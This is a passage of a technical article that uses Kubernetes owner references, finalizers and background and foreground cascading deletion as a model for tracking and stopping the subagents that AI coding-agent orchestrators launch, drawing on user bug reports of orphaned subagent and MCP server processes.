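# Kubernetes owner references and cascading deletion as a model for AI agents that launch other agents

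## Why stopping an orchestrator can leave its subagents running

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, running commands, editing files and calling other software. Many agents can also launch other agents and hand them work. An agent that does this is an orchestrator, and the agents it launches are its subagents. This arrangement is most familiar from coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Antigravity and Cursor, where several subagents in a single conversation may read files, run tests and write code at the same time.

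Stopping an orchestrator does not always stop its subagents. Users of several tools that launch subagents have reported finding orphaned agents, which are subagents that keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many machines, faces a similar problem with the objects it manages. Each object can record which objects own it, and Kubernetes deletes the object once all its owners are gone.

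### Processes that outlive the session

When a user force-quits the terminal window running Droid, Factory's coding agent, the subagents it has launched can keep running. In *Mission/subagent worker processes become orphaned at 100% CPU when TUI session dies*, harshav167 counted 63 of them. They did not exit on their own, and together they used every processor core until macOS reported that it was out of memory and the 64 GB Mac Studio crashed. The count comes from the system's list of processes, but the load figures are rough (the title puts each process at 100% of a core, the text at 15 to 40%).

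harshav167 traced the fault to the way Droid starts its subagents. A background program, the daemon, launches them at the session's request and goes on running when the session dies. The daemon has a sound routine for closing a subagent: a termination signal, then a forced kill five seconds later. Nothing calls that routine when the connection to the session drops. Every 30 minutes the daemon does sweep for leftovers, but the sweep covers terminals and skips the subagents.

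Claude Code users have described much the same problem. SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)* summarises issue 19045 in Claude Code's public bug tracker, which concerns subagent processes that survive the session that launched them, whether that session ended in a crash, a timeout, a Ctrl+C or a normal exit. The host program can also be the cause. In *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal*, a user running Claude Code inside Cursor saw each subagent call leave behind a new process. This did not happen in the ordinary terminal, and Cursor suspected that its own terminal was responsible.

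Most of the other reports concern helper processes rather than agents. Agents connect to databases, browsers and other tools through small programs called MCP servers, which follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A coding tool often starts a new set of these servers for each conversation or subagent. *[Bug] All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*, a post on Google's developer forum about an Antigravity build of 2 April 2026, lists 1,706 leftover processes for one database server after about eleven days of ordinary use, although the user had closed the conversations normally. The post gives their size as about 65 MB each and 14.4 GB in total. These figures are inconsistent, since 1,706 processes of that size would need about 111 GB. Killing all the leftover processes freed about 28 GB of swap space.

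*The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) collects similar complaints about Codex. In the worst one, more than 2,800 leftover processes held about 37 GB of memory on one machine. Each Codex subagent gets its own session, and each session starts its own copy of every MCP server in the user's settings. Each copy uses two processes, so five servers add ten processes per subagent. When the subagent finishes, the shutdown code ends any shell commands but leaves the MCP servers running. The proposed fix was eleven lines long, but the bug reports were still open in mid-April 2026. *STDIO MCP Servers (Docker cmd) per sub-agent never release* describes the same pattern with helpers running in Docker containers, which stayed until the user quit Codex.

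Shell commands started by an agent can also keep running after the application closes. *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, from May 2026, describes four test runs that continued for 19 hours or more at roughly full load, with no terminal window showing them. Cursor confirmed that this was a known bug.

By default, the operating system does not stop a process's children when that process exits. On Linux and macOS, every process records the number of its parent, the process that started it. When the parent exits, the system assigns the child to a caretaker process, usually number 1, and lets it keep running. This had happened to all the leftover Antigravity, Codex and Cursor processes. After that, the system's process table no longer shows who launched the child, which is when someone needs that information to clean up. In Droid, the table never showed which session a subagent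 belonged to, because the daemon was the parent of every subagent and the table has no column for the session that the daemon launched it for.

Some users have written their own cleanup tools. One is theQuert's *cc-reaper*, a set of scripts that find and kill leftover Claude Code processes, including subagents of 180 to 300 MB each. Because the scripts did not launch these processes, they have to guess afterward what owns them. They rely mainly on the process group ID, which child processes inherit and keep after their parent dies, so one command can kill the whole group. Where that fails, the scripts match program names and keep a list of programs they must never kill. They also cannot kill every group that contains a Claude process, because Chrome and Cursor have such processes in their groups and would be killed too.

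These user reports show that the problem occurs in products from five companies, but not how often. Several of the diagnoses are the reporters' own. The vendors have confirmed some of what was reported. For example, Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists, under 11 March, a fix for background shell processes that remained after the subagents that started them had exited.

Sometimes, though, users want agents to keep running. Anthropic's *agent view*, the documentation for a screen that manages several Claude Code sessions, states that a session keeps running after the user closes the screen. Clearing a conversation used to kill background agents, and the changelog for 10 March lists a fix that leaves them running. A platform therefore cannot simply kill every agent that has lost its parent, because it needs some way to tell which ones someone meant to keep.

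### When the list and the processes disagree

Coding tools keep lists of subagents, at least to display them on screen. Cursor users have found that these lists can show stopped subagents as running and miss others that are still running.

kkanaka1 (2026), in *Subagents and nested subagents disappear from chat pane but still running*, had subagents with subagents of their own, on jobs of half an hour or more. They dropped out of the chat pane while files kept changing. Cursor replied that it had since improved this area, and the user had not yet retested. Alan, in *Subagent is stuck immediately in Stopped state*, met another version of the fault in a build of 30 July 2026, where new subagents showed as "Stopped" from the first moment. Cursor answered that the label is usually a display error and that the subagent is still working behind it. It advised against interrupting, which can start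 a duplicate. Some of Alan's subagents really did seem never to start, and the label gave no means of telling the two cases apart. Another user in the thread had to infer from new files in the code repository that a "Stopped" subagent was busy.

Finished subagents can also stay listed as active. In *Zombie "Working" subagent tasks cannot be stopped or dismissed*, subagents whose own transcripts recorded a successful end stayed in the "Working" panel after the user pressed Stop All, reloaded the window and fully restarted Cursor. *Subagent panel stuck on "Starting up"; Stop All does nothing*, from July 2026, describes three subagents that the panel still showed as starting about two hours after they had delivered their results. In *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, an Antigravity user reports that the list showed finished commands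 as running and Stop had no visible effect, while the logging processes attached to those commands really were still running and using a lot of CPU.

If a stop button relies on such a list, its stale entries point to agents that are no longer running, and the button can't stop an agent that has dropped off the list.

Anthropic's release notes show that an inaccurate list of agents can cause practical problems. The changelog for 25 March records background subagents that became invisible after Claude Code condensed a long conversation to save space, which could lead to duplicates. In another release, Anthropic fixed a fault in which brief corruption of the roster of background agents permanently disabled orphan cleanup. It also fixed a stop command that was undone if the agent automatically relaunched at the same time, and messages that failed to reach the right agent because a relaunched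 agent had taken over an earlier agent's name. Keeping a list is evidently not enough. Something also has to compare it repeatedly with what is running, and the list has to survive the failures it is meant to help clean up.

### How Kubernetes stores its objects and cleans them up

Kubernetes runs containers, which package a program with everything it needs. Its smallest unit is the Pod, a group of one or more containers that run together on one machine. Kubernetes stores an object, a structured entry in a central database, for each Pod and for everything else it manages. All access to that database goes through the API server, which receives requests from other parts of Kubernetes and from people using the command-line program kubectl.

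Many Kubernetes objects describe both a desired state and the current state. Controllers, programs that run in a continuous loop, compare the two and act on any difference. For example, to run three copies of a web server, a user creates a Deployment, an object that specifies the program, its version and the number of copies. The Deployment controller then creates a ReplicaSet, an object that specifies how many identical Pods should run, and the ReplicaSet controller creates three Pods. If one fails, the ReplicaSet controller creates another.

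A Deployment creates a ReplicaSet, which creates Pods, much as an orchestrator launches subagents that launch their own. Shutting down either chain poses similar problems. Killing only the Pods doesn't work, because the ReplicaSet controller replaces them. Removing only the Deployment's entry would leave the ReplicaSet in the database, and its three Pods would keep running.

In early versions, the program requesting a deletion had to prevent this. To delete a Deployment, according to a Kubernetes design document, kubectl found every ReplicaSet with matching labels (tags that users attach to objects), scaled each one down, polled until its Pod count reached zero, deleted the ReplicaSets and only then deleted the Deployment. If a user's laptop lost its connection halfway through, the remaining objects would stay in place, and any other client needed its own copy of the routine. Controllers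 also contained cleanup code. The original proposal for a garbage collector, quoted in *Kubernetes GC in v1.3*, was therefore to run the whole cascade on the server and keep its logic in one place.

The resulting component, the garbage collector, watches the objects in the system and sends the API server a delete request for any object whose listed owners are all gone, according to Kubernetes' *garbage collector*. At first users had to write the owner onto each object by hand, but from version 1.4 controllers did this for the objects they created. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection*, the official documentation, uses the Pods left behind when somebody deletes a ReplicaSet as its stock example. Before version 1.7, deleting a Deployment could still remove its ReplicaSets but orphan the Pods, unless the user chose one particular deletion mode, as Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* (2021) notes.

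Agent tools in 2026 are in some ways where kubectl was then. Codex's shutdown code covered shell commands but missed the MCP servers, and Droid's sweep covered terminals but missed the subagents. As a safety net, the Antigravity user suggested a background task that would regularly look for helper processes belonging to no active session, much like a garbage collector. An agent is harder to clean up than a database entry because it is a running program and may have started others on machines that its platform does not control. Would a similar record of which agent launched which, kept outside the agents, let a platform stop everything an orchestrator launched?

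## What an owner reference records

In Kubernetes, the record of ownership sits on the dependent, the object that another object owns. Each dependent carries one or more owner references, short entries that each identify one owner. Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet*, the official guide to that type of object, includes a complete example. A user creates a ReplicaSet named frontend, which calls for three identical Pods, and the ReplicaSet controller creates them. One of the three, frontend-gbgfx, has this owner reference:

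| Field | Value on this Pod | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `apiVersion` | apps/v1 | The version of the Kubernetes interface that defines the owner's type |
| `kind` | ReplicaSet | The owner's type |
| `name` | frontend | The owner's name |
| `uid` | e129deca-f864-481b-bb16-b27abfd92292 | An identifier that belongs to this owner alone |
| `controller` | true | This owner manages the Pod |
| `blockOwnerDeletion` | true | In one mode of deletion, the owner has to wait until this Pod is gone |

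According to Kubernetes' technical reference, *OwnerReference*, the first four fields are required and the last two are optional. No field records the owner's namespace. A namespace is a named partition of a cluster, the set of machines that one Kubernetes installation manages. An owner must be in the same namespace as its dependent unless the owner belongs to the cluster as a whole.

A Pod's owner reference identifies the particular ReplicaSet on whose behalf the ReplicaSet controller manages the Pod. Despite its name, the reference's `controller` field does not point to that program, which looks after every ReplicaSet in the cluster.

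To check whether an owner still exists, the garbage collector needs the address at which the API server offers objects of that type. The `kind` field does not supply this address, and working it out can take more than 20 requests, according to Kubernetes' *OwnerReference Resource Field* (2019), a proposal to add the missing information as a seventh field. The specification for version 1.36, from 2026, still has only six fields. If `kind` names a type that does not exist, the garbage collector reports an error and waits. If it names the wrong existing type, the garbage collector finds no matching owner and deletes the dependent immediately. For example, an entry that gave frontend's kind as Deployment would get a working Pod deleted.

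### Why a name is not enough

Kubernetes allows people to reuse names. Only one ReplicaSet in a namespace can be named `frontend` at a time, but after someone deletes it, a new one can take the same name. Kubernetes also generates a UID for every object, and no two objects share a UID during the cluster's lifetime, as Kubernetes' *Object Names and IDs* explains.

Suppose a user deletes frontend and, a second later, creates a new frontend that runs a newer version of the program. Kubernetes usually deletes the old ReplicaSet at once and its Pods afterwards, so the three old Pods may still be running when the new ReplicaSet appears. If their owner references held only a name, the garbage collector would look for a ReplicaSet named frontend, find the new one and leave the old Pods alone. The ReplicaSet controller would count them as the three Pods that the new frontend needs and create no others,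 so the old version of the program would keep running indefinitely.

The UID prevents this. The old Pods' references contain the UID beginning e129, and the new ReplicaSet has a different one. The shared code that controllers use to claim objects compares UIDs (Kubernetes, 2016), so the ReplicaSet controller ignores the old Pods and creates three new ones. Six Pods may run for a short time before the garbage collector finds that the original owner no longer exists and deletes the old three.

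Claude Code's misdirected messages, which went astray when a relaunched agent took over an earlier agent's name, came from the same kind of ambiguity.

However, a UID identifies a database entry, and the thing the entry describes can change. Kubernetes keeps a Node object for each machine in the cluster. If someone rebuilds a machine under its old name without deleting its Node object, Kubernetes treats the new machine as the old one.

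### Creating children and finding them again

The dependent stores the owner reference, so creating a dependent and linking it to its owner takes a single write. The ReplicaSet controller includes the reference in the request that creates the Pod, and the ReplicaSet does not have to change. The owner must already exist, since the reference needs its UID.

Finding all the children of an owner takes more work. The ReplicaSet frontend has no list of its Pods, so a program has to find them by going through the Pods and reading their owner references. To avoid doing this constantly for every type of object, the garbage collector keeps a graph of owners and dependents in memory, indexed by UID, and updates it whenever an object is created, changed or deleted, according to the Kubernetes design document for foreground deletion. If the garbage collector crashes, it can rebuild the graph from the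 owner references on the objects.

An owner reference still contains the owner's UID after the owner is gone, which lets the garbage collector identify the dependent as a leftover. The process table on Linux and macOS, by contrast, no longer shows a parent once it has exited.

The garbage collector acts only on objects that list an owner. If a controller created a Pod, then crashed before sending a second request to add the owner reference, the Pod would have no recorded owner and would stay until somebody noticed it. Including the reference in the first request avoids this problem. If the owner is deleted while that request is on its way, the new Pod refers to a UID that no longer exists, and the garbage collector deletes it.

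Cluster API is a project that uses Kubernetes objects to create and manage whole clusters. Its *Owner References* guidelines require developers to create every object with an owner reference already set, so that no objects leak. A controller can later replace the first owner with a more suitable one. The rule matters because Cluster API relies on the garbage collector to delete a cluster. A Machine object typically belongs to a MachineSet, which belongs to a MachineDeployment, which belongs to a Cluster, and a missing owner reference anywhere in that chain could leave machines behind.

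Under the guidelines, Cluster API's controllers should also keep checking for lost owner references and restore them, because some tools, such as the backup program Velero, may remove them. The controllers should also keep the `apiVersion` field up to date, because Kubernetes eventually stops serving old versions and garbage collection could then fail.

### Controllers that fought over the same Pods

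Labels are an older and looser way of connecting objects. A selector picks out all the objects with particular labels. The ReplicaSet frontend, for example, selects Pods with the label "tier: frontend". A match shows only that a Pod has the right label. Users can put the same label on any number of Pods or change it at any time, and several selectors can match the same Pod.

Many objects have both labels and owner references. Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents* gives the example of a Service, an object that provides one stable network address for a group of Pods. Other objects, called EndpointSlices, hold the addresses of the individual Pods. Kubernetes uses labels to find a Service's EndpointSlices, and each EndpointSlice also has an owner reference. The garbage collector does not use the labels.

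Controllers originally used labels to identify their Pods, which caused problems when selectors overlapped. Suppose a ReplicaSet calls for three Pods and a ReplicationController, an older type of object with the same purpose, calls for five, and both selectors match the same Pods. When there are five Pods, the ReplicaSet's controller deletes two, and the ReplicationController's controller then creates two more. The cycle repeats, so neither object stays at its target for long, and the constant requests can destabilise the API server.

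Overlapping selectors also misdirected notifications. A controller that has created a Pod waits for a notice that the Pod exists. If Kubernetes matched that notice to the wrong ReplicaSet, the controller would keep waiting, and users would see a kubectl command hang. Some controllers broke ties by always choosing the oldest match, but this didn't help when the overlapping controllers were of different types, such as a ReplicaSet and a ReplicationController.

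*ControllerRef proposal* (gmarek and enisoc, February 2017) proposed that each object have at most one controller reference, which is an owner reference with its `controller` field set to true. The API server would reject any change that gave an object a second one. Controllers would use this reference, rather than labels alone, to decide which Pods to manage and where to send notifications.

The proposal stores the controller reference on the object so that it survives a crash and other programs can read it. The built-in controllers run inside one program, the controller manager. If the record existed only in that program's memory, a crash would erase it, and the controllers would have to divide up all the Pods again, perhaps differently. The other programs that need to read it include standby copies of the controller manager and controllers written by outside developers. If an orchestrator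 keeps its list of subagents only in memory, a crash would erase the list too, and other programs could not read it.

gmarek and enisoc considered two other designs. One was a central component that would assign objects to controllers, but it would have been hard to make this work for every type of object that outside developers might invent. The other was a separate field for the manager, outside the list of owner references. They rejected it because the two records would have interacted in complicated ways whenever an object was deleted or changed hands.

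The proposal also gives controllers three rules. Under "take ownership", a controller adds a controller reference to everything it creates, and it may claim an existing object only if that object has no controller reference. Under "don't interfere", it may not edit, scale or delete an object it does not own, except to adopt one under the first rule. Under "don't share", it may not count another controller's objects towards its own target. In the example, the ReplicaSet would end up with three Pods and the ReplicationController with five others, and the controllers would stop deleting and recreating Pods.

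These rules are mostly conventions. The API server enforces the limit of one controller reference per object, but a badly written controller with sufficient permissions could still delete another controller's Pods. The proposal also did not make overlapping selectors safe. If several controllers try to claim the same group of unmanaged objects, each may end up with only some of them. That can destroy a Deployment's record of past versions or cause data loss in a StatefulSet, which Kubernetes uses for databases and other programs whose copies are not interchangeable. gmarek and enisoc therefore continued to treat overlapping selectors as user error.

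### Creator, manager and owner

An object's creator may not be its current manager. If a user creates a Pod by hand and a ReplicaSet later takes it over, the user is still the creator, but the ReplicaSet determines whether the Pod should exist. Kubernetes used to record the creator in a note on the object, the created-by annotation, and several parts of the system used it to identify the current manager. One was `kubectl drain`, which clears the Pods off a machine before maintenance. gmarek and enisoc proposed that these parts check for a controller reference first and fall back on the annotation if there was none.

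An object's owner does not have to manage it. An object can have several owner references, at most one of which is a controller reference, and the garbage collector treats them all alike. For example, two applications could both own a configuration object they share without either one managing it. Deleting one application would then leave the configuration in place for the other.

Multiple owners make it harder to predict what a deletion will do, because someone who deletes one owner has to know about the others to tell whether the dependent will be deleted too. The Cluster API project advises developers to add owner references only where necessary, and to treat more than one on the same object as an exception.

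### How a controller adopts a Pod

Adoption happens when a controller finds an object that has no manager and adds its own controller reference. The shared code in Kubernetes goes through these steps when the ReplicaSet controller, working on behalf of frontend, comes across a Pod:

1. It reads the Pod's controller reference. If the UID there belongs to another owner, it leaves the Pod alone. If the UID is frontend's, the Pod is already frontend's, and the controller checks only that the labels still match. If they don't, it removes the reference and releases the Pod.
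2. If the Pod has no controller reference, the controller checks that its labels match frontend's selector, that both objects are in the same namespace and that nobody has started deleting either of them.
3. Before its first adoption in each round of checks, it fetches a fresh copy of frontend's entry from the API server, because its own copy may be out of date. If someone has just deleted frontend, it stops.
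4. It asks the API server to add the controller reference to the Pod. The request includes the Pod's own UID, so it fails if a different Pod has since taken the same name.
5. The API server checks whether the Pod has acquired another controller reference in the meantime. If so, it rejects the request.

The last step settles any race without communication between the two sides. Suppose two ReplicaSets match the same unmanaged Pod, and the controller tries to claim it for both at the same moment. The API server applies one request first. The other request then fails because the Pod already has a controller reference. When the controller retries the failed claim, it finds the other ReplicaSet's UID on the Pod and leaves the Pod alone.

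Kubernetes lets users delete a ReplicaSet and keep its Pods running, which involves removing the Pods' owner references. Without the fresh check in step 3, a controller working from an old copy of the ReplicaSet could undo that choice by claiming the Pods again for the ReplicaSet being deleted.

Adoption lets a user replace an owner without interrupting the work. The user can delete the frontend ReplicaSet, keep its Pods and then create a new ReplicaSet with the same selector. The new ReplicaSet adopts the Pods but does not update them to match a new specification. Releasing a Pod is useful for debugging. If an engineer changes the label on a faulty Pod, the ReplicaSet releases it and creates a replacement, and the engineer can examine the original.

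Because adoption depends on labels, a ReplicaSet can also adopt the wrong Pods. In an example from Kubernetes, a user creates two Pods by hand that run a different program from frontend's Pods but happen to have the label "tier: frontend". If frontend already has its three Pods, it adopts the two new ones, which brings the total to five, and immediately terminates them. If the user creates the two Pods before the ReplicaSet, frontend adopts them and creates only one Pod of its own, so two of its three Pods run a different program even though all three are supposed to be identical. StatefulSets have a stricter rule and adopt a Pod only if its name also fits the pattern they use for their own.

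### Who may hold up a deletion

Writing an owner reference affects the owner as well as the dependent, which created a security problem. Foreground deletion keeps an owner in the database until its dependents are gone, and in the first draft of that feature, any dependent could delay its owner's deletion. As the Kubernetes project has documented, someone with permission to edit only one object could therefore hold up the deletion of an object they had no rights over. They could add an owner reference to their own object, pointing at the other one, and then keep their object from being removed. One way to do that would be to give it a finalizer, a marker that prevents an object's removal until some cleanup is done, and never do the cleanup.

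The developers closed the loophole by adding the `blockOwnerDeletion` field. A dependent now delays its owner's deletion only if this field is true, so the API server can check requests to set it. According to Kubernetes, version 1.7 introduced this check as an admission controller called `OwnerReferencesPermissionEnforcement`. An admission controller is code in the API server that can refuse a change before the server stores it.

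Kubernetes' documentation is inconsistent about which permission a user needs. The design document and the field's current specification both require permission to delete the owner, but the guide to admission controllers requires permission to update the owner's finalizers. The guide is probably correct, because the error message users receive when they fail the check also mentions finalizers.

The same admission controller also stops people from changing an object's owner references unless they have permission to delete that object. This is sensible because a false reference can get the object deleted. If someone replaces a Pod's real owner with one that doesn't exist, the garbage collector will delete the Pod.

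Neither check runs unless an administrator enables OwnerReferencesPermissionEnforcement, which is not among the admission controllers that Kubernetes 1.36 turns on by default. On a cluster with the standard settings, anyone who can edit a suitable object can still use the loophole from the first draft. The Kubernetes guide to ownership describes the check but doesn't mention that it is off by default.

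OpenShift, Red Hat's commercial version of Kubernetes, does enable the check by default. A user of Capsule, a tool for dividing a cluster among several teams, filed a bug report because OpenShift refused to create a namespace when Capsule lacked permission to set `blockOwnerDeletion`, and another team put its plans to adopt Capsule on hold. Red Hat's *"oc create job" fails with "cannot set blockOwnerDeletion"* describes a refusal on OpenShift 4.15, when a user without special privileges tried to start a scheduled task by hand. The new task would have had the schedule as its owner, and the user had no right to set finalizers on the schedule. Developers who write their own controllers in Go may have to request the permission explicitly, according to Operator SDK, a toolkit for building them.

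## Three ways to delete an owner

The garbage collector leaves an object alone as long as the object's owner exists. When someone deletes the owner, the garbage collector helps carry out one of three kinds of deletion, depending on the request. In background deletion, Kubernetes removes the owner immediately and deletes its dependents afterwards. In foreground deletion, the owner stays in the database until the dependents that block its deletion are gone. Orphaning deletion removes the owner and leaves the dependents running.

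### How the garbage collector finds leftovers

The garbage collector runs inside the controller manager, alongside the built-in controllers. Kubernetes' *package garbagecollector*, the documentation of its code for version 1.33, describes much the same procedure as the original design quoted in *Kubernetes GC in v1.3*:

1. The garbage collector watches all the types of object that clients can list, watch and delete, apart from a few that it ignores. The API server notifies it whenever an object appears, changes or disappears.
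2. A single thread uses these notices to update the graph of owners and dependents, which is indexed by UID.
3. The same thread puts objects that need checking into a queue. When an object disappears, the thread queues all its dependents. When a new object has an owner that isn't in the graph, the thread queues the new object.
4. Workers take objects from the queue. For each one, a worker goes through the owner references and checks with the API server whether each owner still exists.
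5. If at least one owner exists, the worker moves on. If none does, it sends the API server a request to delete the object.

Each deletion produces another notice, and the procedure repeats from step 3 for the deleted object's own dependents. Each step handles at most one level of dependents, but the repetition eventually deletes a tree of any depth.

The original design also had a slower method, a scanner that would regularly put every object in the cluster into the queue. The graph was there "for optimization, not for correctness", and with it the garbage collector needs a full scan only when it starts. If the graph wrongly shows that an owner is gone, the API server's answer in step 4 keeps the dependent from being deleted. But if the graph wrongly shows that an owner still exists, the dependent isn't queued, so no worker checks it. An agent platform could similarly use its list to pick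 out agents that may be orphaned, then check with the machine or service running them before stopping any.

If a missing ReplicaSet had a thousand Pods, checking each Pod's owner separately would mean looking up the same ReplicaSet a thousand times. To avoid this, the garbage collector caches the UIDs of owners it has found to be absent. This is safe because an absent owner can never come back, and any replacement gets a new UID. As the Kubernetes developers pointed out when they discussed adding this cache, nobody can predict a future object's UID and put it in an owner reference.

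### Which objects it deletes

The garbage collector deletes an object if the object has at least one owner reference and none of its owners still exists. Kubernetes' *ObjectMeta*, the reference for the fields that all objects share, says only that an object is deleted if "ALL objects in the list have been deleted". An empty list of owners technically meets that condition, but the garbage collector's workers skip any object whose list is empty. A Deployment that a user creates by hand normally has no owner references, so the garbage collector does not delete it.

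After somebody deletes a ReplicaSet, Kubernetes deletes the Pods left behind. Those Pods still have owner references, which contain the UID of a ReplicaSet that no longer exists. The official guide to garbage collection is misleading where it describes them as objects that "no longer have owner references". If someone removed the references, the garbage collector would leave the Pods running, and orphaning deletion relies on this.

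An object with two owners remains if only one of them is deleted. For example, if two applications own a configuration object, a worker that checks the object leaves it in place as long as either application exists.

### How finalizers delay a deletion

Foreground and orphaning deletion both depend on finalizers. A finalizer is a short string, such as `kubernetes.io/pv-protection`, in a list on the object. It identifies a cleanup task but usually contains no code for it. A component of the system must do the task and then remove the string from the list.

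Kubernetes' *Finalizers* gives the example of a PersistentVolume, an object that represents a piece of storage. While a Pod is using the volume, the volume has the pv-protection finalizer. If a user tries to delete the volume during that time, the API server keeps it and writes a `deletionTimestamp` on it, and its status changes to "Terminating". When the Pod stops using the volume, Kubernetes clears the finalizer and, since no others remain, deletes the volume.

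Once the timestamp is set, nobody can cancel the deletion or add another finalizer, although people with the right permissions can still remove existing ones. A user who changes their mind has to let the deletion finish and create a similar object.

An object can have several finalizers, and the responsible components may finish in any order. A fixed order could cause a deadlock, with the first component waiting for something that only a later one produces. A component can also crash after doing its cleanup but before removing its finalizer. When it restarts, it will find the finalizer and repeat the cleanup, so the original design requires that repeating it does no harm. Outside developers can add their own finalizers without registering them with the API server. Finalizers have no time limit, so an object can get stuck if nothing removes its finalizer.

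The kubectl command can report that an object is deleted while the object still exists. Kubernetes' *Using Finalizers to Control Deletion* (2021) gives an example in which a small configuration object has a finalizer that no component handles. When the object is deleted, kubectl prints that it has deleted it, but the object remains, with a `deletionTimestamp`. The command keeps running in the background and ends only after the finalizer is removed by hand. The printed message shows only that the API server accepted the request, while the end of the command shows that the object is gone.

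Pods take time to disappear even without finalizers, because their containers have to stop first. If a user requests a Pod's deletion with a grace period of 30 seconds, for example, the kubelet, the Kubernetes program that runs containers on each machine, sends the containers a termination signal and kills any that are still running 30 seconds later. After some cleanup, it removes the Pod from the database. Droid closes a subagent in the same two stages, with five seconds between the signal and the kill.

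### Background deletion

Kubernetes' *Use Cascading Deletion in a Cluster* shows how to delete a Deployment named nginx-deployment in each of the three modes. The Deployment owns a ReplicaSet named nginx-deployment-6b474476c4. Suppose this ReplicaSet owns three Pods. Each Pod's owner reference points to the ReplicaSet, and only the ReplicaSet's reference points to the Deployment.

To delete the tree in the background, a user runs `kubectl delete deployment nginx-deployment`. Background deletion is the default, so adding `--cascade=background` doesn't change the result. A program that contacts the API server directly sends a DELETE request with the `propagationPolicy` field set to "Background".

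The API server adds no finalizer. Unless the Deployment already has one, the server immediately removes the Deployment from the database. It replies with the status "Success" and the Deployment's name and UID.

When the garbage collector receives notice that the Deployment is gone, it queues the ReplicaSet. A worker finds that the ReplicaSet's only owner no longer exists and deletes the ReplicaSet. The garbage collector then queues the three Pods and deletes them for the same reason. Their containers may keep running until the grace period ends.

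Just after the reply, the cluster might therefore have no Deployment but still have a ReplicaSet and three working Pods. Until the garbage collector deletes the ReplicaSet, the ReplicaSet controller keeps replacing any Pod that fails. If the garbage collector is down, the API server still removes the Deployment and reports success, but the cleanup doesn't start until the garbage collector is running again.

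Top-down deletion removes each owner before its dependents, which keeps controllers from replacing what the garbage collector deletes.

The success reply confirms only that the Deployment is gone. To find out whether its Pods are gone too, a user has to search for them. The Pods' owner references contain the ReplicaSet's UID, not the Deployment UID given in the reply, so once the ReplicaSet is gone, they no longer lead back to the Deployment. The user has to rely on labels, as in `kubectl get pods -l app=nginx`, or on similar names. A record that stores only each agent's immediate parent would have the same weakness. If an orchestrator launched a subagent that launched others, and the platform deleted the subagent's entry before theirs, nothing in their entries would identify the orchestrator.

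### Foreground deletion

For foreground deletion, the user adds `--cascade=foreground` to the kubectl command, or a program sets `propagationPolicy` to "Foreground". The API server then sets the Deployment's `deletionTimestamp` and adds a `foregroundDeletion` finalizer, but does not remove the Deployment yet. The garbage collector is responsible for clearing the finalizer. The API server returns the updated Deployment in its reply.

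This time the tree disappears from the bottom up, as the design document from Kubernetes sets out:

1. The garbage collector notices the timestamp and the finalizer. It records in its graph that the Deployment's deletion is in progress and queues the ReplicaSet.
2. A worker checks the ReplicaSet. The Deployment is still in the database, so the ordinary rule would protect the ReplicaSet, and the Deployment would wait for it forever. The worker therefore counts an owner in foreground deletion as already absent.
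3. The worker deletes the ReplicaSet, also in foreground mode. The ReplicaSet gets its own timestamp and finalizer and stays in the database.
4. The garbage collector deletes the three Pods. They own nothing, so they disappear as soon as the kubelet has stopped their containers and removed them.
5. Each time a Pod disappears, the garbage collector checks the ReplicaSet again. When no Pods are left, it clears the ReplicaSet's finalizer, and the API server removes the ReplicaSet.
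6. The garbage collector then checks the Deployment, finds no remaining dependents and clears its finalizer. The API server removes the Deployment last.

Midway through, an observer sees a Deployment and a ReplicaSet that both have deletion timestamps, along with one or more terminating Pods.

The bottom-up order would fail if the controllers kept working normally, because the ReplicaSet controller would replace every Pod that the garbage collector deleted. To prevent this, gmarek and enisoc also require that once an owner has a `deletionTimestamp`, its controller must do nothing more for it except update its status. When enisoc last edited the proposal, on 6 February 2017, several built-in controllers did not yet fully comply. A platform that shut down subagents before their orchestrator would need a similar rule, because many orchestrators respond to a failed subagent by launching another.

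The Deployment waits only for dependents whose owner references have `blockOwnerDeletion` set to true. According to the Kubernetes guide to ownership, the system sets this automatically when a controller writes the reference, so it is true for the ReplicaSet and the Pods in this example. If a user writes an owner reference by hand and leaves the field out, it defaults to false. The garbage collector will still delete that dependent, but the owner may disappear first.

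Suppose two applications own a configuration object, both references have `blockOwnerDeletion` set to true, and a user deletes one application in the foreground. The garbage collector can't delete the configuration, because the other application still owns it, and it can't delete the first application while the configuration blocks it. It therefore removes the first application's reference from the configuration. The definition of `blockOwnerDeletion` allows this because an owner only has to wait until the reference is gone, even if the dependent still exists.

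The reply to a foreground request confirms only that the API server has marked the Deployment for deletion, which is less than the reply to a background request confirms. The whole tree may still be running. But the requester can then watch the Deployment alone, because by the time it disappears, the ReplicaSet and the Pods should already be gone. The design document calls the mechanism "best-effort" because the garbage collector can miss a dependent that somebody creates at the same moment.

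### When a cleanup counts as finished

Before foreground deletion, the command to delete a ReplicationController returned once all its Pods had begun terminating. The design for foreground deletion was stricter, with cleanup finished only when all the dependents had left the database.

One of their reasons was that a terminating Pod may still have containers running on a machine and using its memory. The kubelet removes the Pod from the database only after the containers have stopped, so the Pod's absence, unlike a deletion request, shows that the machine has its resources back.

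The designers' other reason was that users often want to reuse names. The database stores objects by name, so a new object cannot take a name until the old one is deleted. One user had asked for a way to wait until Kubernetes had deleted all the objects a service depended on, to recreate them under the same names. A signal that the old objects had started terminating would have come too early.

The stricter test makes people wait longer. A foreground deletion takes at least as long as the slowest Pod takes to stop, and it can take much longer if a machine loses its connection to the API server. The Pods on that machine may stay in the database well past their deletion time, because Kubernetes cannot confirm that their containers have stopped. Reporting the cleanup as finished would be wrong, since the containers may well still be running.

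The designers expected kubectl to use foreground deletion by default, with a `--wait` option that users could switch off to get background deletion and an immediate return. Kubernetes made background deletion the default instead, so an ordinary `kubectl delete deployment` waits for the Deployment to disappear but can return while its Pods are still running. To make the command wait for the whole tree, users have to request foreground deletion.

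Agent platforms have to make the same decision about their stop buttons. A platform could report success when it has sent a termination signal, when the subagent's main process has exited, or when everything the subagent started has exited too. In Codex, finished subagents left their MCP servers running, and a check on the subagents alone would not have detected those servers.

### Orphaning deletion

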